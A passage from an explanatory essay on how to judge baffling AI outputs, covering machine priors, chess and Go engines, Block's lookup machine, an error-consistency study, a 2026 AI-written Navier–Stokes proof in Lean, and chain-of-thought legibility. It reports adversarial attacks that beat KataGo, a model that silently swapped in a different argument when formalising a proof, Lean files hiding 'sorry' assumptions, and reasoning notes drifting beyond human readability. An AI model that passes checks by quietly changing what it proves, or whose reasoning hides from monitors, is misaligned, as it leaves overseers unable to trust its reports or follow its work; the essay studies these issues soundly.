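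One test of whether a machine is natural is whether short programs can translate between it and some ordinary machine. But the test doesn't settle which machine counts as ordinary, and it may also exclude few machines. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε at one in a thousand, a machine with a dogmatic prior needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but it can also be short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter also discuss Markus Müller's attempt to pick out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

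*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Another idea is to average over all universal machines, but someone would have to choose the weights. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging allows exactly the same class of priors as choosing one machine.

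Some evidence suggests that ordinary choices of machine work reasonably well. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness tested agents on environments they generated from random programs, using a simple machine based on the tiny programming language BF. The results were sensible, and small changes to the machine made no important difference. But they tried only one basic machine and called the result a single data point.

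People can reasonably exclude the contrived machines, just as they can exclude the theory that Deep Blue's only goal was to move its rook. But they have to rely on judgement to do so, because nothing in the mathematics favours one universal machine over another.

Even a natural machine might not help much in judging unexplained responses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's Υ score depends almost entirely on the rest. An agent could be brilliant or hopeless in all the more complex environments with hardly any effect on its score.

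### Tasks with an agreed score

Most disputes about particular responses don't require a measure of general intelligence. In chess and Go, people agree that the aim is to win, so they don't have to infer a reward function from the moves. They are also judging play in only one environment, so they don't have to weight it against others. So neither result prevents anyone from saying that AlphaGo's move 37 was good or that Deep Blue's rook move was bad.

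This verdict is narrower, because it covers only how good a move was for winning a game, not how well the same system would do in engineering or medicine. It also depends on assuming that the system's aim was to win. That assumption was very safe for Deep Blue, because its engineers had programmed it to win, but they knew this from building the machine, not from watching it play. When a language model that has learned its habits from huge amounts of text gives a strange answer, the aim may be much less clear.

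Some verdicts about intelligence are better than others, even though they all need assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who already knows the whole policy and so has nothing left to predict. Real observers see only a small part of the policy, and as Dennett argued, assuming that a chess player wants to win helps them predict the rest. Assuming that a program just wants to make whatever moves it makes doesn't help them predict any move they haven't seen.

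The reversed theory, that the program wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing, predicts the same moves as the sensible theory. Anyone who accepts it has to explain why engineers who wanted a winning program gave it the opposite aim and then made it fail at that aim every time. The program's behaviour can't refute the reversed theory, but everything else people know about how the program was made counts against it.

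Two people who disagree about whether a response was stupid can ask each other what aim they have in mind and what range of tasks they care about. They may find they were answering different questions. If they agree about the aim and the tasks and still disagree about the response, at least one of them is wrong.

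## What results can show when the reasons cannot be followed

When people agree on how to score the results of a system's choices, they can judge the system by its *track record*, meaning its scored results over many cases, even if nobody can explain the choices. On the strongest version of this view, a good enough track record is all we need to trust a strange move.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

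Yudkowsky asks in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) what he can mean by calling Kasparov a great chess player when he can't predict Kasparov's moves. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their play. He can only guess the move he would choose himself, so in any given position he would make the same guess for both.

But he does expect Kasparov to win, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that belief. The more likely he thinks a Kasparov win is, the better a player he takes Kasparov to be. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but he can be confident of arriving. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight and knows the city well enough.

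One reader of the essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, yet nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another replied that anyone who knew the chance of each bounce could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, whereas to predict Kasparov's win we also have to know that he is trying to win. A third reader's example is harder to dismiss. A thermostat set to 20°C does steer towards a result, and we can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on.

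The thermostat shows that a predictable result isn't enough for intelligence. How hard the result is to reach also matters. A thermostat only has to switch the heating on and off, while Kasparov has to find good moves in a huge number of positions against an opponent trying to stop him.

### Vingean uncertainty

*Vingean uncertainty* is when someone can predict that a more capable agent's actions will succeed, but not what those actions will be. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a human of greatly amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains why the actions can't be predicted, using the example that anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

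Being unsure what Deep Blue will play differs from being unsure what a random player will play. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn. Arbital imagines a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your probabilities. If you gave a strange knight move a 3% chance, RandomBlue plays it 3% of the time. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

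A surprising move should therefore change your expectations in opposite directions, depending on which program plays it. If Deep Blue plays the knight move, it must have rated that move above the one you thought best, so you have probably missed something and your position is worse than you believed. If RandomBlue plays it, the move is probably bad, and you can expect to win sooner.

This reasoning assumes that Deep Blue chose the move. In 1997, a bug made it put a rook on d1, so for that turn it was more like RandomBlue.

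### The same bafflement with two different records

An example with invented numbers shows how much the record matters. Suppose a strong chess engine and a weak one each play 100 moves, and experts later use a much better program to check which of the baffling moves were good.

| Engine | Baffling good moves | Baffling blunders | Chance that a baffling move is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
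| Weak | 1 | 15 | 1/16 ≈ 6% |

The experts might find moves by both engines equally puzzling, but they should trust the strong engine's and distrust the weak engine's.

Suppose an observer sees one baffling move and doesn't know which engine played it. If she thought beforehand that the two engines were equally likely, she should now lean slightly towards the weak one, because its moves baffle people more often. Of the 26 baffling moves the two engines made, 9 were good, so the chance that this one is good is about 35%.

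She then learns that the engine won its last three games. The strong engine beats those opponents 90% of the time, and the weak engine beats them 10% of the time. Each win therefore multiplies the odds that this is the strong engine by nine, and three wins multiply them by 729. The chance that the baffling move is good rises to almost 80%, although she has learned nothing new about the move.

This is the best argument for letting results decide, because it gives an observer a way to choose between machine failure and human limits without understanding the response. But one in five of the strong engine's baffling moves is a blunder, and she can't tell which from the record. AlphaGo, for example, had beaten Lee Sedol three times in a row when it went wrong after his move 78 in the fourth game.

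### Perfect moves from a table

Some chess programs can play certain positions perfectly without having any reasons for their moves. They look up each move in an *endgame tablebase*, which currently covers every possible position with up to seven pieces on the board. A computer builds the table by starting from checkmates and working backwards. For each position, the table gives the result with perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it.

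Even grandmasters can fail to understand the moves a computer takes from an endgame table. A king and queen can almost always beat a king and rook, and with perfect play need at most 31 moves to win the rook or give checkmate. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne played with the queen against a computer that used such a table to defend, and he failed to win within the 50 moves allowed. He won on his second attempt, after studying the ending.

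A move from a tablebase is certain to be good, even when it is baffling, but hardly anyone would call the program intelligent for looking it up. Results are therefore enough for deciding which move to play, but judging whether the machine is intelligent may also require knowing how it found the move.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block makes the classic argument against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. He imagines a team that writes down every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a questioner types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the questioner answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

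This machine would answer sensibly whatever anyone typed, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a member of the team would have thought of it first. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, but only by using their skill, since he copies each one's moves against the other.

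Tablebases don't fit this explanation perfectly. Nobody thought of their moves in advance, and the programmers who built the tables could not have played the hardest endings themselves. Block's argument doesn't depend on the programmers, though. He allows that the list of conversations could come into existence by itself, but says the machine would still lack the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs. He admits he can't say much about what this richness is.

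The obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Using a rough estimate, he supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations would be

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold for any machine that could conceivably exist. If a defender adds that the machine must avoid such an explosion in size, the definition no longer depends only on behaviour.

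That is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by results, but it matters much less to someone who only uses results as evidence. The table would be impossibly large, so a long run of sensible replies to new questions is strong evidence that a real system is doing something other than looking them up. Go has around 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so AlphaGo can't have had a table for the whole game either. Memorised answers are still a worry for short tests with predictable questions. Block suggests that a much smaller table, with some tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as most people in a conversation.

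*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion, arguing that what the machine says, rather than how it works inside, shows that it isn't intelligent. Block considers one way its replies might reveal this: it could not discuss events that happened after the team finished its list. He answers that an intelligent person might not know the news either.

### How amateurs' prey beat KataGo

An excellent record can also hide a gross weakness. KataGo, the program that reviewed Lee's game against AlphaGo, is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played KataGo repeatedly and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's responses, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

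The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that was already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched about ten million positions before each move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. But the attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start,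 an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to win.

Here KataGo overlooked a threat to its stones that a competent amateur would have seen. An observer who wondered why it was ignoring the threat, and relied on its record, would have wrongly concluded that it had probably seen further ahead than she had.

The record was misleading because it came from games in which such positions rarely arose. In the earlier example, the strong engine's 80% applies only to positions similar to those in its 100 moves, and an opponent who looks for unusual positions can make that figure useless. The attack doesn't show that results are worthless, since the attacker's wins are also results, but someone had to think of collecting them. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players used it to analyse their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited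 the weakness before.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. The original attacker soon lost almost every game against the newer versions, but after more training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and KataGo in turn to beat each other, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo usually uses.

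The table shows how often the attackers won, first in the earlier study and then against each defence. The third column gives roughly how many positions the defending program searched before each move.

| Defending program | Games the attacker won | Search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo without a defence, 2022 | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
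| New program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Each defence that trained KataGo on attacks worked well against those attacks and much less well against new ones. Most of the successful new attacks also used rings, and the differences in shape mattered little to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues say that the defences made attacks require more resources but that none made KataGo as hard to trick as a person. The newest version they tested is from May 2024, so later versions may do better.

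One new attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, predicting that it could take one back. The recapture was illegal under the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. The attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 search steps per move, a superhuman setting, but did less well when KataGo searched more. A spectator who saw a superhuman program give away two stones could easily have taken it for a clever sacrifice.

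Programs can solve some small problems completely, which is stronger evidence than a track record. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 full-board problems about whether a group of stones can survive. The solvers solved each one by finding an answer to every reply that mattered. An opponent can't defeat such a solution with an unusual move, but nobody can solve the whole game of Go this way.

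### Consistency when nobody keeps score

There is no agreed way to score many responses, but an observer can still ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. If a baffling answer comes back every time, it probably wasn't a random slip. This is weaker evidence than a record of success, though, because a system can make the same mistake very consistently, as KataGo did when it misjudged rings.

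Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is consistent in this sense. They divide it into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. At 0, the model makes the same mistakes every time, and at 1, its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

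The researchers measured error in several ways and got similar results. The measure that is easiest to use in an example gives the chosen option a 1 and the others a 0, does the same for the correct answer, and adds up the squared differences between the two sets of numbers. Here are three invented models answering a question with four options.

| Invented model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
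|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Picks each option 25% of the time | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The best of these models has the highest error-incoherence because it has little consistent error left. A high value therefore describes the kind of errors a model makes and doesn't mean that the model is erratic overall.

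Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

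Models often reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing each model's attempts into those with shorter and longer reasoning than usual. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had substantially higher error-incoherence. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model that happens to start with an unpromising approach may both reason for longer and reach an unusual answer.

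Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (systematic error) fell much faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so they seemed to learn to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

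Asking several times and averaging the answers can remove much of the inconsistent part of the error. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging groups of eight answers from the best invented model above would reduce its variance from 0.48 to 0.06 but leave its bias² at 0.12. Averaging would not help the model that always gives the same wrong answer.

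Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a baffling failure will often have no hidden plan behind it, which supports the presumption of failure. But the evidence for this prediction is limited. Much more capable models have appeared since the ones in the study, and the researchers did not investigate why inconsistency grows with longer reasoning. They also think that their tasks rewarded what people wanted, and they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors could become more common than inconsistent ones.

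The study also didn't examine whether observers found the answers baffling, and nearly all of its measurements depend on knowing the correct answer. For some safety questions, the researchers removed the answer options and let the models reply freely, so they could measure how much the replies differed but not how far they were from correct. Variation in free replies is also harder to interpret, since a good writer asked for ten opening lines would write ten different ones. If an engineer asked how to strengthen a bridge and got the same three pages of invented symbols every time, she could rule out a random slip but still wouldn't know whether the advice was good.

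## Checking a proof nobody understands: Navier–Stokes, 2026

Mathematics offers stronger evidence than a track record, because a computer can check every step of a single proof. The proof must be a *formal proof*, which is one written in a machine-checkable language such as Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI published a formal proof, written by its AI systems, that settled one of the best-known problems in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly believed it but could learn very little from it.

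### What OpenAI announced

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. With the fluid's viscosity (its internal friction) set to 1, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f* and ∇ · *u* = 0,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, Δ*u* is the smoothing effect of viscosity and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

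Nobody knew whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Smithsonian magazine treats the problem as a yes-or-no question, in which either the solutions always stay smooth or there is at least one situation where they don't.

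In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B say the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Statements C and D say the flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of Clay's problems. About 10,000 AI agents worked together on Navier–Stokes and exchanged 2.7 million messages. After about 88 hours they had a proof of C and D. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model spent another 17 hours on the Lean version, and on 8 September the company released the Lean proof with a 166-page manuscript.

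In the agents' solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. The fluid's speed grows without limit, but its energy stays finite because the fast region keeps shrinking.

The agents had to find a flow whose velocity becomes infinite while the outside force *f* stays smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and define *f* as whatever makes the equation balance, but *f* would then normally become infinite too. In the agents' flow, the enormous terms in the equation cancel precisely enough to keep *f* smooth. Their proof doesn't decide whether a fluid can blow up without any force, which is the subject of A and B.

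NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) collected mathematicians' reactions two weeks later. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said "the paper is not written for humans". But few of their colleagues thought the proof was wrong.

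These reactions are compatible because they concern different questions: whether anyone has proved the theorem, whether the manuscript's argument is right, and whether anyone understands why the theorem is true.

### What Lean checks and what people have to check

Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The rules are the same whoever wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI systems that produced this one.

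The check can still go wrong if people run it carelessly. An author who can't prove something in Lean can type "sorry" in place of the proof, and the file will still compile, with a warning. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include the mathematician Terence Tao, describes audits in which simple filters let through files that hid such assumptions, though stricter checks by the kernel caught some of them. Lean users now have tools such as SafeVerify, which rechecks the proof with the kernel and checks which axioms it relies on.

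The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is 0, because it is convenient for every division to have an answer. Lean will therefore accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. The library also sets a function's derivative to 0 wherever the derivative doesn't exist. If someone stated the Navier–Stokes problem in Lean but forgot to require a smooth velocity, wildly jagged functions might count as solutions, and Lean would accept correct proofs about them.

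Formal statements sometimes contain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues report that an audit of five collections of Lean problems and their offshoots found 4,833 possible faults. The auditors confirmed 398 of them mechanically, including false statements and theorems that were true only because nothing could meet their conditions.

The risk is probably much smaller for a famous problem that many experts have reason to examine. They can check the statement without reading the proof, by comparing a limited number of definitions, such as those of the equations, the force and the energy, with Clay's official text. Jiang and colleagues still think the Lean code can't settle whether the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

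Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the code compiled as expected and that, on this basis, mathematicians seemed to agree that the proof was correct. The theorem has therefore very likely been proved, although that judgment depends on people having read the statement properly as well as on Lean.

### The manuscript and the Lean proof differ

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean had not verified the argument in OpenAI's manuscript. Most people who heard that Lean had verified OpenAI's proof would assume that this was the argument it had checked.

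The paper begins with a much easier theorem, which says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra was given a written proof that relied on the factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asked to write the argument in Lean. Those factors are wrong, since at *x* = 0 they give −1 while the original expression gives 1. GPT-6 Astra used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof that compiled, although the written proof was still wrong.

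An AI system told to produce a Lean proof succeeds when Lean accepts one, so if the written argument contains an error, the system has a strong incentive to replace it with a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches between the manuscript and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns a lemma about an operation, *N*<sup>−1</sup>, that undoes a derivative in a certain direction. The lemma limits how large the first *m* derivatives of the result can be, given the size of the derivatives of the original function *F*. The manuscript's version uses only the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the corresponding theorem in Lean uses the first *m* + 5, so it is weaker.

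The manuscript's count of *m* + 4 derivatives looks right. It splits *F* into waves of different frequencies *k*. If the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are bounded, the strength of each wave is at most roughly |*k*|<sup>−(*m*+4)</sup>. Undoing the derivative can multiply this by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives can multiply it by |*k*|<sup>*m*</sup>. This leaves |*k*|<sup>−3</sup>, and the sum of these terms over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies is finite because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof estimates the waves differently and needs one more derivative.

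The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the manuscript uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method, and the manuscript's bound doesn't follow from it.

Neither mismatch is evidence against the theorem, since the Lean proof reaches its conclusion by its own argument. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". They argue that it doesn't guarantee that the manuscript is right, so referees should treat the manuscript like any other paper, but they don't claim that the manuscript is wrong.

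Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The task is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. A perfect automatic translator for all mathematical texts is therefore impossible, but people can still compare one manuscript with one Lean proof. The researchers did this for these two bounds, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

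In OpenAI's defence, its repository, as Bastounis and colleagues quote it, offers formalizations "of the results presented in" the manuscript. This need not mean that every step was translated, but a reader could easily take it that way, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse one of the manuscript's lemmas.

Manuscripts by OpenAI's systems sometimes contain serious errors. In October the company released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, which numbered 719 in the version that Jiang and colleagues examined. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts in a different area of mathematics from the Navier–Stokes theorem, because a shared sign error had invalidated a construction they relied on. A reader who trusted those three because the Navier–Stokes theorem had passed Lean's check would have been misled.

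### Rewriting the proof for people

The best evidence that people can follow the manuscript's argument is a "readable and accessible version" by Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University. They began it in September 2026 with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and finished it in November with *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. They say they have made no original mathematical contribution.

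In their account, the construction starts with a swirling flow that speeds up as it shrinks towards a point. Beyond a certain distance from its axis, the flow satisfies the equations exactly, and near the axis it very nearly does. But the ring-shaped region in between has a large imbalance in momentum, which a smooth force could not offset.

The proof corrects this imbalance with rapid ripples, which Lei and Ren call pulses. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, whose average need not be zero. Similarly, cos *x* averages 0 over a full wave, while cos² *x* averages ½. With the right strengths and directions, the ripples' average effect cancels the imbalance.

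Ripples can carry momentum only in certain directions, so the proof has to use an original swirl that needs momentum carried only in those directions. The swirl first strengthens each ripple by sliding neighbouring layers of fluid past each other, and then viscosity damps the ripple. This keeps the ripples short-lived and confined to a small region.

Each correction leaves new errors, but they are smaller, and further corrections reduce them again. In the end, what remains fades so quickly as the blow-up approaches that a smooth force can supply it. The speed still becomes infinite. If the blow-up happens at *t* = 1, the fluid's top speed is eventually at least a fixed multiple of

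(1 − *t*)<sup>−(1+δ)/2</sup>,

where δ is a positive number below 1/200. Whenever the time left shrinks by a factor of 100, this minimum rises by slightly more than a factor of 10.

None of this requires concepts that people lack. Lei and Ren point out that mathematicians have long used oscillations to produce a chosen average effect in a fluid, though under slightly different constraints. The difficulty in September seems to have been mostly with the writing. Gómez-Serrano complained to NPR that the manuscript didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. The case therefore supports only the mild version of the claim that the limits are human, since people lacked time and a clear explanation.

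Even so, the readable version is much longer than the original, with more than 170 pages in Part I and more than 100 in Part II. Lei and Ren also changed some of the steps. For example, they cancel the entire imbalance at a point where OpenAI's manuscript cancels only its largest part. Even if their version has no errors, it doesn't confirm every line of the manuscript, but it makes a fatal flaw in the overall strategy much less likely.

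AI proofs can reach readers in a more understandable form. In May 2026, mathematicians checked an AI result on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Alon and colleagues explained the argument in a companion paper, so readers didn't have to either trust a machine or struggle through its manuscript. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof three days after its agents found it, which left little time for anyone to write a similar explanation.

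### The review by December 2026

Official acceptance will take years, even if reviewers approve the proof. Under the prize rules described in Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026), a solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. If the Clay Institute then decides the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. A prize could not come before late 2028, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim one.

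Institutions have described the result cautiously. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". According to Jiang and colleagues, Clay described the problem on 11 September as "apparently" settled. *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, an explainer that the website Naru News last checked on 21 November, says mathematicians were still checking the solution.

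This caution doesn't suggest that anyone had found a serious mistake. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of Clay's problems, online in 2002, and the institute didn't award the prize until 2010.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer's help. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that any map needing a fifth colour must contain at least one of well over a thousand patterns. They then used the computer to show that the smallest such map could not contain any of them, because removing the pattern would leave a smaller map that also needed five colours.

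Many mathematicians were unhappy with a proof that nobody could check by hand. Even the part that people were supposed to check was long and so complicated that it was one reason four other mathematicians gave up trying to verify the proof in the 1990s. They wrote a simpler proof instead, with 633 patterns, though it still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a program similar to Lean, and hardly anyone has doubted the theorem since.

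A readable proof can also be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-color theorem that mathematicians could follow, and they accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Understanding an argument, or feeling that one does, is weaker evidence that it is correct than a formal check.

The two machine proofs were hard to understand for different reasons. People knew Appel and Haken's strategy from the start and left the individual cases to a computer. With Navier–Stokes, people had every detail of the proof before they understood its strategy. In that respect the Lean proof is rather like the translated machine literature that Lem imagined.

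### What a verified proof is worth

One view is that a verified proof is valuable even if nobody follows it, because it answers the question. People can stop looking for a proof that smooth forces never cause a blow-up, and they can use the theorem to prove others. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, shrink OpenAI's solution and place it inside another smooth flow, which they have adjusted so that the two don't interact. They conclude that for a fluid starting from rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can cause a blow-up, provided the size of the change is measured in a fairly forgiving way.

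Their construction uses the blow-up as a ready-made component. Mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they have never read, but they usually expect that somebody has understood those proofs.

The other view is that the answer was never the main point. Maynard told NPR that the problem was also about "the human understanding behind it". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, hoped that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would provide new tools for studying complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence. Knowing only that solutions can blow up provides none of that. Buckmaster is hardly neutral, since he accuses OpenAI of knowing more about his work than it admitted, which the company denies. But several other mathematicians also told NPR that the manuscript was virtually unreadable.

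The geometer William Thurston later said much the same about the four-colour theorem. He thought the controversy was mostly about people's wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct.

Both views seem right about what they value, and the dispute is partly about who should do the extra work. OpenAI's system found the proof in under four days, but human readers needed months to explain it clearly. If companies keep releasing hundreds of manuscripts at a time, people will probably be able to trust many more theorems than they can explain. In September OpenAI set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share its results, but according to NPR the group won't advise the company on how fast to pursue new results.

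### Why few answers come with a checker

People's difficulty in understanding this proof is almost no evidence of a mistake in the theorem, because Lean would have rejected a faulty formal proof whether or not anyone could read it. Lean's check therefore provides the independent evidence needed to overturn the presumption that an unexplained answer is a failure. The difficulty does matter for the manuscript, where human readers are still the main safeguard against errors.

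Few other subjects allow a check like this, because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, and a proof relies only on agreed axioms and rules of logic. Solved chess endgames come close, but nobody has proved that AlphaGo's move 37 was the best available.

Outside mathematics and games, a machine can usually check only part of an answer. If an AI system proposed a strange bridge design, a formal proof could show that the bridge would carry a given load according to certain equations, but not that those equations described the soil under the bridge or the steel the builders received. For baffling medical advice, there may be no exact statement to prove.

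Lean can't check the rest of what the agents wrote either. It checked their final proof, but their 2.7 million messages contain no single theorem for its kernel to accept or reject. For the same reason, it can't check the working notes that language models write before they answer. Those notes can drift so far from ordinary language that people can no longer read them.

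## When a model's written reasoning becomes unreadable

Researchers call a language model's working notes its *chain of thought*. People read them to find out how the model reached an answer or whether it is about to do something harmful. This only works if the notes are *legible*, meaning a reader other than the model can follow them.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce a sample from OpenAI's GPT-5. It came to light when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model:

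> Wanted ' ".  
> Ok.  
> But forging above ' ".  
> Ear illusions.  
> Better: We'll ' ".  
> Now final code steps:

Readers can guess only from the last line that the model was working on a program. Most odd language from models is much milder. An online translator for "Claudish", the style of Anthropic's Claude models, turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". Readers may find the original irritating, but they can work out what it means.

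### Why training can change the language

A language model first learns to write by imitating human text. What happens to its reasoning after that depends on the kind of training.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns from examples that contain a question, written reasoning and an answer, so its own reasoning becomes more like the reasoning in the examples. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes its own reasoning and a program checks the final answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0.

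The reward depends on the reasoning only through the answer that follows it. Training makes a strange phrase more common if it tends to come before correct answers, and nothing in the reward removes a phrase that makes no difference to the answer. The resulting shift in a model's language away from ordinary human usage is called *language drift*.

### Three readings of unreadable reasoning

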